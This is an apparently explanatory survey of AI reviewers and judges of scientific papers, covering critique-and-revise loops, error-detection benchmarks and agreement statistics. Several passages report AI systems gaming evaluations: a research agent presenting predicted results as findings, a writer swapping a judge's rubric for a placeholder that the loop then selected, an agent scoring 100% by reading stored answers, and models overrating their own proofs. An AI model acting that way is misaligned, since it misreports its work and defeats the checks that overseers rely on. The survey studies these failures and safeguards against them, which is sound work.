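*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) was a larger experiment that simulated a whole cycle of scientific writing and review. A research agent wrote a paper on the same topic as each of 100 papers that people had submitted to the ICLR conference. An AI reviewer scored both sets, and papers averaging below 6 out of 10 went back for revision, for up to six rounds in total. The latest version of the study uses GPT-5.5 as the reviewer, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro as checks.

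The research agent predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them, and the papers presented these predictions as findings. To keep the predicted results from looking too good, Li and colleagues capped each claimed improvement at the size reported in the matching human paper. Rewriting could not make these papers valid, because their numbers did not come from measurements. A reviewer that sees only the text has no direct way to discover this.

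All three reviewers nevertheless gave the machine-written papers higher average scores, by 0.14 to 0.33 points. Two people then judged each of the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewer most favoured the machine-written paper, without knowing who had written which paper. They preferred the human paper in 56.7% of their judgments and the machine-written one in 33.3%. These pairs were the most likely to include the reviewer's mistakes, so the result doesn't show how often people would disagree with the reviewer in general.

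GPT-5.5 had looked reliable beforehand. On a separate set of 100 human papers, its scores correlated with human scores at 0.53, and it predicted 80% of the conference's decisions. But that set had no borderline papers, and getting clear cases right is weak evidence that a judge can tell similar papers apart.

After revision, GPT-5.5's average score rose from 4.99 to 5.29 for the human-written papers it sent back and from 5.37 to 5.80 for the machine-written ones. The other two reviewers' averages rose by a little under 0.3 points in both groups. Some of the increase may be chance, because a paper selected for a low score tends to score higher the next time even if nobody changes it.

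Some of the improvement was real. For 22 pairs of original and revised papers, people examined the criticisms that appeared in the first review but not the second. After setting aside those that required new experiments or figures, they found that the revision had addressed 81 of 174 (47%). Li and colleagues conclude that AI reviews can improve papers, particularly weak ones. But the other 93 criticisms disappeared from the review without being resolved, and a loop that treats a missing criticism as a solved problem would have counted them as fixed too.

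Nobody in this check rated the overall quality of the revised papers or looked for new faults. The loop also revised only low-scoring papers, so its effect on high-scoring ones is unknown.

The papers that never satisfied the reviewer were mostly human-written papers about the failures or risks of AI systems, such as audits of bias. Over five revisions, GPT-5.5's average score for them fell from 5.00 to 4.75, although ICLR had accepted several. If the main finding of a technical report is that a product doesn't work, a similar judge in a revision loop might keep requesting changes the report doesn't need, and the writer might eventually soften the finding.

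Rewriting can raise scores even when the content is supposed to stay the same. When a language model reworded 40% of the text of human-written papers, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This brought the average close to the pass mark of 6 without any new evidence, though clearer wording can be a real improvement. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) found in *Review Arcade* that automated rewriting raised the overall AI-review scores of 36% of 984 papers.

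### Loops that worked

The loops with the best results all restricted the writer. They protected the original findings in some way and improved things the writer could fix with the material available. The evidence that the text got better is stronger for some of these loops than for others.

The best evidence from human readers is for a system built at Meta and described in *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A language model first searched for a rubric whose scores predicted how often a machine-learning paper would be cited a year later. A writer then revised papers to score higher on it. The writer could replace specific passages but not rewrite the whole paper, and the program blocked changes to the tables of results. Each new attempt started from the best-scoring version so far.

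People with machine-learning experience then compared the original and revised versions of 364 papers without knowing which was which. Three people judged each pair, and a majority preferred the revised version in 287 cases, or 79%. This is much stronger evidence of improvement than a rise in the loop's own score, because the people judging had no part in the revision.

The readers chose the version they thought was better overall, and the improvements were mostly in clarity and presentation. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the writer may have introduced small inaccuracies, for example in a description of a method. A reader who prefers the clearer version may not notice them.

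*AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) let its writer run experiments, so the writer could fix a wider range of faults. The study took 25 rejected and five borderline ICLR papers, along with their code, and revised each one five times. When a reviewer asked for a missing comparison, the writer could run it and report the result, but it was not allowed to replace the paper's main contribution. The AI reviewer saw only the current version, not earlier drafts or scores.

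That reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 for the original papers to 6.53 for the best revision of each. The average score from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a separate system that had no influence on the revisions, rose from 5.50 to 6.15. This gain of 0.65 points is a little over half the 1.16-point gain from the loop's own reviewer. Both gains are probably somewhat too high because they use the highest-scoring of several revisions. The outside score is better evidence than the loop's own, but it does not prove that the science improved, since no human readers rated the revised papers.

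The reviewer's comments seem to have contributed to the improvement, because the papers improved much less when the writer had the same tools but, instead of those comments, received an identical general request each round to review its own work.

Checking changes against records can also stop a writer from satisfying a measure without fixing the underlying fault. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured six weaknesses common in machine-written papers, including repeating earlier sections, citing work without explaining its relevance, and including tables that the text never mentions. It then compared several ways of revising 390 machine-written papers.

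Telling the writer exactly what the measures were and where the problems were improved some of the scores, often without improving the paper. In one case, the writer removed a repeated sentence and lost four citations with it. In another, a table needed a mention elsewhere in the paper, and the writer filled the conclusion with references to three sections, three tables and two figures, most of which only told readers where to look.

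The team's own system gave the writer similar information but had a second model check every changed paragraph against the original paper, the experiment outputs and the code. If these did not support a change, the system restored the earlier paragraph. For the unmentioned table, the system added a single reference where the table supported a claim, and stated what the table showed.

After three rounds, the papers' scores were closer to those of human-written papers than with any other method tested. The remaining gap was 63% smaller than with the next best method, a general request to Claude Code to improve the paper. However, these scores are on the same six measures that guided the revision. A smaller gap also isn't always a better result. Without the check against the records, the writer got even closer to the human scores, but in 23% of rounds it broke a basic safeguard, such as keeping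 all citations and reported numbers intact. This never happened with the full system.

Restricting edits to particular sections may also help with long reports. In the system described in *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026), one editor reads the complete draft and lists conflicts and repetition, and other editors then revise only their assigned sections. Extra editing rounds raised an automatic measure of readability on average, though the trend differed between two test sets. The team warns that its editors can still omit useful details.

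These loops could not fix a weak idea. *AppliedScientist* resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 concerning a paper's novelty or significance. Vats and colleagues checked whether the reviewer had invented the remaining objections to novelty. Fourteen of the 17 cited specific earlier work, and in every case that work existed and supported the objection. More rounds would not have helped, because these papers needed a different idea or a more modest claim about the one they had.

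## Which designs make AI review of long papers more reliable?

The simplest design gives a model the whole paper and requests a review in a single prompt, without specifying which parts to check most closely. Most alternatives divide the work by passage, by type of problem or among several models. Others check the reviewer's objections or limit how its verdict is used.

### Reading one passage at a time

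OpenAIReview, an open-source system from the University of Chicago, reads a paper in order:

1. The system splits the paper into passages of roughly equal length.
2. A model checks each passage against the neighbouring passages and a running summary of everything before it.
3. A separate call adds any new definitions, equations, assumptions and claims to the summary.
4. After the last passage, the system drops duplicate comments and merges those about the same problem.

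The prompt lists what to look for, such as wrong formulas, inconsistent notation and overstated claims. To limit false alarms, the model must first check whether the surrounding text resolves a concern. In the sensor report, if the running summary still contained the claimed average error when the model reached the appendix on the reference thermometer, the model could detect the conflict between them.

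In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (June 2026), Nguyen, Hao and colleagues compared this design with a single prompt. They planted errors in 74 papers from eight fields, including genomics and econometrics, and ran the two most expensive models on 24 of them. The table shows detection rates on those 24.

| Model | Single prompt | OpenAIReview |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 68.1% |
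| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0% | 55.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 31.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31.4% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 14.7% | 33.0% |

Every model did better with OpenAIReview, but the choice of model mattered more. GPT-5.5 with a single prompt found more errors than any of the four cheaper models did with the full system. All six models ran without their reasoning modes, so both sets of results may understate what they can do.

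Detection improved mainly for errors that a reader needs context to recognise. With GPT-5.5, it rose from 67.0% to 85.2% for flawed experiments and from 67.0% to 83.3% for false claims, but only from 45.8% to 47.3% for small changes to equations, such as a flipped sign. These equation errors are visible within one line, so a summary of earlier pages doesn't help much.

Some of the improvement may come from making more comments. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 averaged 19 comments on a separate set of conference papers, and Nguyen and colleagues did not measure false alarms. Two other systems, 'coarse and Reviewer3, report only the five to ten most important problems, and they found 20.7% and 26.5% of the errors. They are therefore poor at exhaustive checking, but their few comments could still be the most useful ones. Nguyen and colleagues also checked 40 of the planted errors and found that 33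 were clearly valid, five were ambiguous and two were not errors.

The same study tested whether the AI reviewers could tell strong papers from weak ones. It used ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 and 2022, sorted by citations, awards, peer-review scores or a mix of these. A reviewer counted as right about a pair of papers if it made more comments on the weaker one. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 was right in 83% of pairs. Reviewer3 and a single prompt to DeepSeek-V4-Flash both reached 80%, so this ability doesn't seem to depend on reading a paper passage by passage.

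The 83% accuracy is also a poor guide to how well models judge drafts. Most of the comparisons paired papers from the top of a scale with papers from the bottom, while two drafts of one report are usually close in quality. Accuracy was 66% when highlighted conference papers were paired with randomly chosen rejected ones. The papers were also several years old, so the models may have known some of the famous ones from training.

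Nguyen and colleagues also ran OpenAIReview as a public website, using Claude Opus 4.6. It produced 1,360 reviews containing 27,587 comments. Users voted on only 690 comments, liking 407 and disliking 283, a ratio of 1.44 to 1. A language model then sorted the disliked comments by the likely reason:

| Likely reason for the dislike | Share |
|---|---|
| False alarm | 38.5% |
| Correct, but the author dismissed it | 22.3% |
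| Trivial | 17.3% |
| Unreasonable demand for detail | 15.2% |
| Error in converting the document | 6.4% |

Users marked 41% of the comments they disliked as resolved, and 24% of those they liked, probably because this was also a way to clear away comments they disagreed with. A critique-and-revise loop would be wrong to count every resolved comment as a repaired fault.

### Spending more effort on the hard parts

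*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that divides a paper by theme, because passages of equal length are rarely equally difficult. One agent groups the pages into segments, such as theory or experiments, and gives the harder segments more computation. Other agents each review one segment, with the whole paper as context. A final agent merges their reports and uses Google search to catch references to papers or theorems that don't exist.

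The team tested the tool on 26 mathematics and computer science papers containing 29 real errors in equations or proofs, which had led to corrections or retractions. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%), while the tool, using the same model, found 26 (89.7%). In one paper, the single call accepted a false claim about a class of mathematical spaces, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. A test on real errors is more persuasive than one on planted errors, but this sample is small and the result doesn't count false alarms. The model's training data may also have included information about some of the errors, since they were already public.

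Google offered earlier versions of the tool to authors before the STOC and ICML conference deadlines. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program* (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues) reports that the tool reviewed about 4,500 ICML papers in January 2026, and that only the authors saw the comments. Of the 869 people who answered a survey, 92.1% said they would use it again. Among authors whose papers included theory, 35.4% said it had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. Among those whose papers included experiments, 31% said they had run new ones because of it.

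It is less clear how helpful authors found the feedback, because the retrospective reports that 73.3% rated the comments "very" or "mostly" helpful, while the later paper reports 90.7%, based on 733 responses. In the later paper, 64.8% of respondents at ICML and 55.8% at STOC found the feedback mostly or entirely factual. In an automatic loop, the model revising the paper may act on a false objection that a human author could ignore. NeurIPS later offered its authors the same tool, also before submission and with the feedback kept out of the review process (NeurIPS, 2026).

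### Staged review at AAAI

The AAAI-26 pilot, which produced 22,977 reviews, divided the work by type of problem. Biswas and colleagues first converted each PDF to text and gave the model both versions, since conversion can damage equations and tables. The model then went through five stages:

1. **Story:** how the paper defines its problem.
2. **Presentation:** whether the paper is clear.
3. **Evaluations:** whether the experiments are sufficient, with the option of running Python code.
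4. **Correctness:** whether the mathematics and algorithms are right, also with Python.
5. **Significance:** how the paper relates to earlier work, with web search.

Each stage received the results of the earlier stages. The system combined all the results into a first review, checked it for unsupported claims and conflicts with the paper, and revised it. Another automatic check looked for problems such as revealed author identities, and a person inspected its critical findings. The organisers also ran the first 30% of papers through the five stages and read samples of the output before processing the rest.

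To test the system, the team planted 783 errors, each designed to test one of the five stages, in papers from the previous year's conference. The table shows the share of errors found by a single prompt, by the stage responsible, and by the final review.

| Type of error | Single prompt | Responsible stage | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35.3% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 52.0% | 56.6% |
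| Evaluations | 51.6% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 26.0% | 53.2% | 44.8% |
| All | 42.9% | 61.4% | 63.9% |

The individual stages already showed most of the improvement, so asking about one type of problem at a time seems to account for much of it. The test did not switch off the tools or the self-critique, so their separate contributions are unknown. The final review omitted some errors about significance that the responsible stage had found. A system that condenses its findings should therefore keep the full list so that someone can check what it dropped. This test did not count false alarms either.

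The survey of authors and committee members drew 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review from −2 to +2. AI reviews scored higher on six of nine criteria and lower on three:

| Statement about the review | AI average minus human average |
|---|---|
| Identifies technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raises points not considered before | +0.61 |
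| Suggests better presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggests better research design | +0.49 |
| Is thorough | +0.48 |
| Overemphasises minor issues | +0.38 |
| Contains technical errors of its own | +0.22 |
| Makes wrong or unhelpful suggestions | +0.11 |

Among committee members, 46.6% thought the AI review caught something a human would have struggled to catch, but 49.4% thought it missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their view of the paper. In written comments, the most frequent criticism was weak judgment of novelty and significance, followed by nitpicking and excessive length. Responding was voluntary, and authors were more favourable than committee members, so the averages may not represent everyone who received a review.

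The AAAI reviews contained no verdict, and adding one could be risky even if each step of the review looks sound. In *Beyond Final Decisions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-14B summarised papers, criticised them, suggested improvements and then accepted or rejected them. On a scale from 1 to 5, another model gave nearly 5 for how well the suggestions fitted the criticisms, but only 1.3 to 1.4 for how well the criticisms and suggestions supported the decision.

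Qwen2.5-14B made better decisions when it saw only its own review notes than when it also saw the paper. With the paper in the prompt, it went back to accepting too many papers. The model is old and fairly small, but the remedy is easy to try with a newer one by asking for the verdict in a separate call that includes the list of confirmed faults but not the paper's claims about its own success.

### The case against AI reviews

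In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue that today's AI systems should not write reviews of scientific papers. At a minimum, they argue, an AI reviewer must preserve the variety of views that several human reviewers provide, and authors must not be able to raise its scores without improving the science. The current systems they tested met neither condition.

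To measure variety, the team compared reviews of 60 papers submitted to ICLR in 2026. Reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88 when AI reviewers wrote them and 0.81 when humans did, where 1 means identical. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. The difference between AI and human reviews was much smaller among the 75,800 real reviews from that conference, about a fifth of which a detector had classed as fully AI-written. Similarity is not always a fault, since two reviewers who both spot the decisive error will write similar reviews, but authors learn little from a question that would fit any paper.

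The team tested whether scores are easy to manipulate by giving a model each paper and its AI review and having it rewrite the paper without new experiments. This amounts to one round of a critique-and-revise loop. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points out of 10 across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewer, at a cost of about $0.25 per paper. The edits were mostly stylistic, and the more substantial ones were mostly interpretations that the results did not support. Some papers may also have become clearer, which would justify part of the increase.

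Scores from AI-written reviews were also worse than scores from human reviews at predicting which papers the conference would accept. In a randomly chosen pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper would have the higher average score from human reviews about 82% of the time, and from AI-written reviews about 71% of the time. Part of this gap may be because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more scores removes more noise.

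Human reviewers are inconsistent and biased too, but Baumann and colleagues argue that different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when a committee combines their views. Models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, and a rewrite that fools one model can fool the others. In Baumann and colleagues' simulation, AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores.

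These arguments apply more strongly to AI scores and decisions than to a list of specific errors, which an author can check one by one. The paper itself acknowledges that AI may suit tasks whose results people can verify quickly, such as finding invented references. For any use that affects acceptance, it calls for tests of resistance to manipulation, acceptably few false alarms, and publication of the prompts and model versions.

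Two conferences designed experiments of the kind the paper calls for. In 2026, NeurIPS randomly assigned volunteer reviewers to work without a model, with a model they could use freely, or with a model and structured guidance. Senior committee members rate the reviews without knowing which method produced them. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, planned to show authors AI reviews after they had responded to the human reviews, and to ask how accurate the AI reviews were. Unlike a satisfaction survey, which measures only whether people liked a model's help, the NeurIPS design can test whether that help improves a review.

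### Pooling findings is different from voting

Shared mistakes also limit a panel of judges, though the effect depends on how the panel combines its results. A panel can pool its findings, keeping every problem that any judge reports, or it can vote and follow the majority verdict. If five judges read the sensor report and only one notices the inaccurate reference thermometer, the pooled list includes the problem, but in a vote the report passes by four to one.

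Pooling several systems' findings raises detection. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, the six models together found 83.3% of the planted errors, 11.7 percentage points more than GPT-5.5 alone. Litvak's systems also caught more errors when pooled, finding 93 of 100.

The drawback of pooling several review passes is a longer list to check. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a reviewer that reports ten possible problems per pass and has a 10% chance of finding the one critical error. Ten passes produce about 100 reports, and even if the passes are independent, there is a 35% chance that none of them finds the error. Pooling therefore works best with different models, clear responsibility for each part of the paper, and a final step that removes duplicates and false alarms.

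Voting helps only if the judges make different mistakes. Three independent judges that are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78.4% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time. In a July 2026 audit, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured where real judges fall between these extremes. They assumed that a judge's chance of being right, *q*, varies from question to question according to a beta distribution:

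*q* ~ Beta(*ps*, (1 − *p*)*s*), with *s* = 1/ρ − 1

Here *p* is the judge's average accuracy and ρ is the correlation between the errors of repeated votes. If ρ is close to 0, the judge has about the same chance of being right on every question, and extra votes help. If ρ is close to 1, the judge is almost always right on some questions and almost always wrong on others, so asking again changes little. For a judge with 70% accuracy and a ρ of 0.8, the formula predicts that a majority of three votes will be right 70.2% of the time.

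On LLMBar, a set of short answers designed to mislead judges, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Independent votes would not have helped this judge either, because it was right less than half the time with a single vote.

The formula's accuracy across all the panels is better evidence. Predictions that treated votes as independent had a typical error of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, another set of short answers. The formula reduced these errors to 0.8 and 0.4 points, although it was helped by using a ρ estimated from the same votes.

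These panels were repeated votes by one model, but panels of models from different developers also did worse than independent voters would have. Nobody has repeated the audit on long reports, but the judges of programming feedback and of computer tasks also tended to accept the same bad work. The minority veto tried on the programming feedback is a compromise between the two methods, because a few objections are enough to reject a text.

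Another option is to let judges debate. When Qwen3-4B debated with the stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy on LLMBar rose by 24 points to 89.7%. GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so the debate was no better than using the stronger judge by itself. Yang and colleagues warn that their program counted unreadable first-round replies as votes for the first answer and did not record how often this happened.

### Changing the judge changes the score

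The same audit compared different judges on the same texts. Replacing Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-4B raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%, but moving from one MiniMax release to the next never made a reliable difference. The best judge varied by test set, with GLM-5.1 leading on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM and a third model on a set of chatbot answers. On one set of technical support answers, the largest Qwen3 model matched the human labels less often than the smallest (53.0% vs. 59.5%), though this could be chance.

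Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable in a critique-and-revise loop. If a provider updates the judge model between rounds 2 and 3, a rise in score from 6 to 7 may have nothing to do with the revision. The program should record the exact model version and, after any change, have the new judge rescore the earlier drafts.

### Mechanical checks that the judge can't overrule

An ordinary program can detect some faults without a language model judge. It can check whether a file opens, whether a citation has disappeared or whether a total still adds up, and it will give the same answer every time. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) recommends giving such checks more authority than the judge.

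Wahi's loops revise the instructions of AI agents that review contracts and code. In an early version, the writer replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without scores, and the program silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was close to the average reference score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the program selected the placeholder as the best rubric.

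The later design separates the roles. One model diagnoses failures, another proposes a small change, and a judge reviews the proposal. None of them can apply it. A change has to pass through these steps:

1. A program checks the change against fixed rules, such as a limit on the number of edits. A failure here is final, even if the judge would approve.
2. The judge reviews the change and can reject it.
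3. The program applies the change and runs the tests again. If the pass rate falls, it restores the earlier version.

This sequence also saves money. The first step costs almost nothing, while the judge used on the order of ten thousand tokens and the tests used tens of millions.

In about 50 rounds, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals. Six were changes that the judge had approved but that made the results worse, in one case cutting the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The total includes the empty rubric, which a person found, so not all 13 were automatic catches. Wahi also did not compare the loop with one that lacked the checks.

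Another safeguard is to include a test case that no honest agent can pass. One agent scored 100% on 47 contract cases, including one that wrongly required it to report a full stop as a serious violation. It had found the answers in stored files, and without access to them it scored 68.1%.

A loop for reports can easily copy the first step. For the sensor report, a program could compare the average error in the summary with the one in the results table, reject any revision that changes a measurement, and limit how many paragraphs change per round. The third step is harder to copy because a report has no tests to rerun. This is a serious gap because the third step caught all six harmful changes that the judge had approved.

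Wahi also found that making the judge write its reasons before its score helped more than rewriting the rubric. Four attempts to improve the code quality rubric brought no progress. Putting the reasons first raised exact agreement with the reference scores from 23 of 54 code folders (42.6%) to 28 (51.9%), though the original rubric had already matched 25. People had scored only 15 of the 54 folders, and a model adjusted to match them had scored the rest. The change takes almost no effort, but the evidence for it is thin.

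### Trained verifiers for mathematical proofs

Instead of improving a judge's instructions, developers can train the judge itself. Mathematical proofs suit this approach because experts largely agree on whether a proof is valid. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a judge, which they call a verifier, to list the problems in a proof and then give it 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for a fatal flaw. The reward depended on how close this score was to an expert's:

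score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

Under this reward, a verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score earns full reward even if the problems it lists are imaginary. The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward became its reward for accurate scoring multiplied by the meta-verifier's score, with a further requirement on format. If the verifier correctly scored a proof 0 but invented all the errors, the meta-verifier could give its report 0, and the total reward would be 0 instead of 1.

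With this change, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed equally accurate. That quality was measured by the meta-verifier, so the improvement partly reflects the meta-verifier's own criteria. Checking a reported error is easier than finding one, and the team used this to label new proofs automatically. Several verifiers looked for errors, and a reported error counted only if most checks confirmed it.

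When a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained the proof-writing model as well as the verifier, rewarding it for both good proofs (weight 0.76) and honest assessments of them (weight 0.24).

For the hardest problems, the system began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It revised the best proofs in response to the reported issues for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. In expert grading, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks. Requiring a proof to pass every check is much stricter than a majority vote, because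 a single objection keeps the proof in revision.

General-purpose models are less reliable at this task. In *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026), GPT-5.5 at its highest effort accepted 78.9% of valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of invalid ones. The share of invalid proofs it rejected fell to 55.1% when it also had to give the right reason and location. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 94.0% of valid proofs but rejected only 49.0% of invalid ones, or 39.1% with the right reason.

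Few technical reports have a standard as clear as that of a proof, and expert labels for training would be expensive. However, a separate model call can, without extra training, use the relevant passages to check whether each objection is valid before the writer sees it. Bianchi and colleagues' error checker included a similar step, though about one in six of its objections was still wrong.

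## How should a judge's agreement with experts be measured?

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which the judge and the experts reach the same verdict. It can be high even when the judge misses most of the bad work. Suppose experts read 100 technical reports and pass 90 of them. A judge passes 95 and rejects five, of which three deserved it:

| | Experts pass | Experts reject | Total |
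|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 88 | 7 | 95 |
| Judge rejects | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 91 of the 100 reports but rejects only three of the ten bad ones. A judge that passed every report would agree with them on 90.

### Cohen's kappa and its limits

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement with this formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

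Chance agreement is the agreement the raters would reach if they assigned verdicts at random but kept their overall pass rates. In the example, both would pass a report in 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of cases and both would reject it in 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%, so chance agreement is 86%. Kappa is therefore (0.91 − 0.86) ÷ (1 − 0.86), or about 0.36. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

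Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad work in the sample, so kappas from samples with different mixes are not comparable. A judge that gives the right verdict on 90% of good reports and 90% of bad ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the reports are bad, but 0.43 if only 5% are. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports an extreme case in which two sets of ratings of legal summaries matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11 because nearly all the summaries got the same rating.

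Some researchers avoid kappa on lopsided samples for this reason. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which estimate chance agreement differently. For the 100 reports above, PABAK is 0.82 and AC1 is 0.90. But a judge that passed every report would get 0.80 and 0.89, so these statistics barely reflect whether the judge stops any bad reports.

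Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend averaging the acceptance rate on good work and the rejection rate on bad work. Neither rate depends on the mix of good and bad work. In the example they are 98% and 30%, so balanced accuracy is 64%. The choice of statistic can decide which judge looks better. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 cases, 8.3% of which violated a safety rule. The first caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other cases, while the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge scores higher on ordinary accuracy (90% against 85%) and on kappa calculated from the same counts (0.42 against 0.38), but the first scores higher on balanced accuracy (81% against 75%).

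Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the true positive and true negative rates, which suits Collot and colleagues because they want to compare how often different models misbehave. But in a critique-and-revise loop, one kind of error may matter much more than the other.

### When rank correlation is better

Many judges give scores instead of verdicts. Ordinary kappa counts a judge's 7 and an expert's 8 as complete disagreement, so researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge using a five-level scale matched the experts' score exactly in 66.7% of cases and was within one level in 98.5%, and the weighted kappa was 0.84.

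Rank correlation is the better measure when only the order matters, for example when a program has to pick the best of several drafts. The usual version, Spearman's, replaces each rater's scores with ranks. If there are no ties among *n* texts, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of the squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Rank correlation is the wrong measure for a judge that decides whether a report is good enough, because it can't detect leniency. Suppose experts score four reports 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the judge scores them 7, 8, 9 and 10. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is a perfect 1, whereas swapping the judge's middle two scores would lower it to 0.8. But with a pass mark of 7, the experts would pass one report and the judge would pass all four.

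When a loop chooses between drafts, the relevant measure is how well the judge's scores correlate with the experts' across versions of the same report. Landesberg found that this correlation can be much lower than the overall one.

### A judge can be consistent and wrong

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) made the largest recent comparison of these measures in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and collected about 541,000 judgments on three sets of mostly short answers. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with humans in 79% to 85% of cases, but their kappas were 0.38 to 0.51, a drop of 33 to 41 points for each judge. The drop averaged about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench, a set of paired good and bad answers.

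Chance agreement alone can't explain the drop from 85% agreement to a kappa of 0.48 on MT-Bench, although Norman and colleagues attribute the drop to it. They put chance agreement at about one third, and at that level 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. Much of the drop is probably due to ties, because the 85% figure leaves out comparisons that humans called a tie and kappa apparently includes them. At the same level of chance agreement, a kappa of 0.48 would correspond to about 65% agreement, almost the same as the 66% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4 with ties included. An agreement figure is hard to interpret unless the study explains how it counted ties.

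The ranking of the judges changed with the test. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, where the labels record people's preferences, but the second-lowest on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is correct. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend testing judges on both kinds of label.

Judges were also tested on whether they gave the same verdict when asked again. A judge can be consistent in this sense and still be wrong. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge tested, with an agreement between its own runs of 0.992 out of 1, but it chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time. An unbiased judge would choose each position equally often. On JudgeBench, swapping the order of the answers changed 37% of Qwen's verdicts. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a consistency of 0.988 but favored one position in about 62% of cases.

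A judge with little average preference for either position can also give unstable verdicts. MiniMax M2.7 favoured neither position by more than two percentage points, but swapping the order changed 18% of its verdicts on MT-Bench. The changes in the two directions mostly cancelled out. Some of these changes were probably random, since MiniMax M2.7 was also one of the least consistent judges. Anyone testing a judge should therefore count the verdicts that change, as well as how often each position wins.

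### Checks that need no expert labels

Repeating a judgment or swapping the order requires only more calls to the model, which makes these checks cheap even for long reports. Similar checks change the text in ways that should not affect its quality:

| Check | Example with the sensor report | What a change in the verdict or score reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the judgment | Score the same report five times | Random error, and how large a gain between drafts must be to mean anything |
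| Swap the order | Compare the old and new drafts, then show them the other way round | Position bias |
| Reword | Replace "averaged 30 readings" with "calculated the mean of 30 readings" | Sensitivity to phrasing |
| Reformat | Add blank lines or indent the paragraphs | Sensitivity to layout |
| Pad | Explain each step at greater length without adding information | Credit for length alone |

Judges differ widely on these checks, as the order swaps in LongJudgeBench showed. Results also depend on the judge's settings. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts with the randomness setting at zero, but as few as 70% with it at one. The check should therefore use the same settings as the loop.

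Verdicts had almost no link to answer length in any of the 21 judges. This result comes from one prompt and short answers whose lengths varied naturally, so it doesn't replace testing judges on padded reports.

Yang and colleagues would also check what the program records when it can't parse a judge's reply, because a default score like the one in Wahi's early loop would look like perfect consistency.

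A judge that gives every report a 7 would pass every check in the table. The tests therefore also need to include edits to the reports that should change the verdict, such as planted errors.

### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

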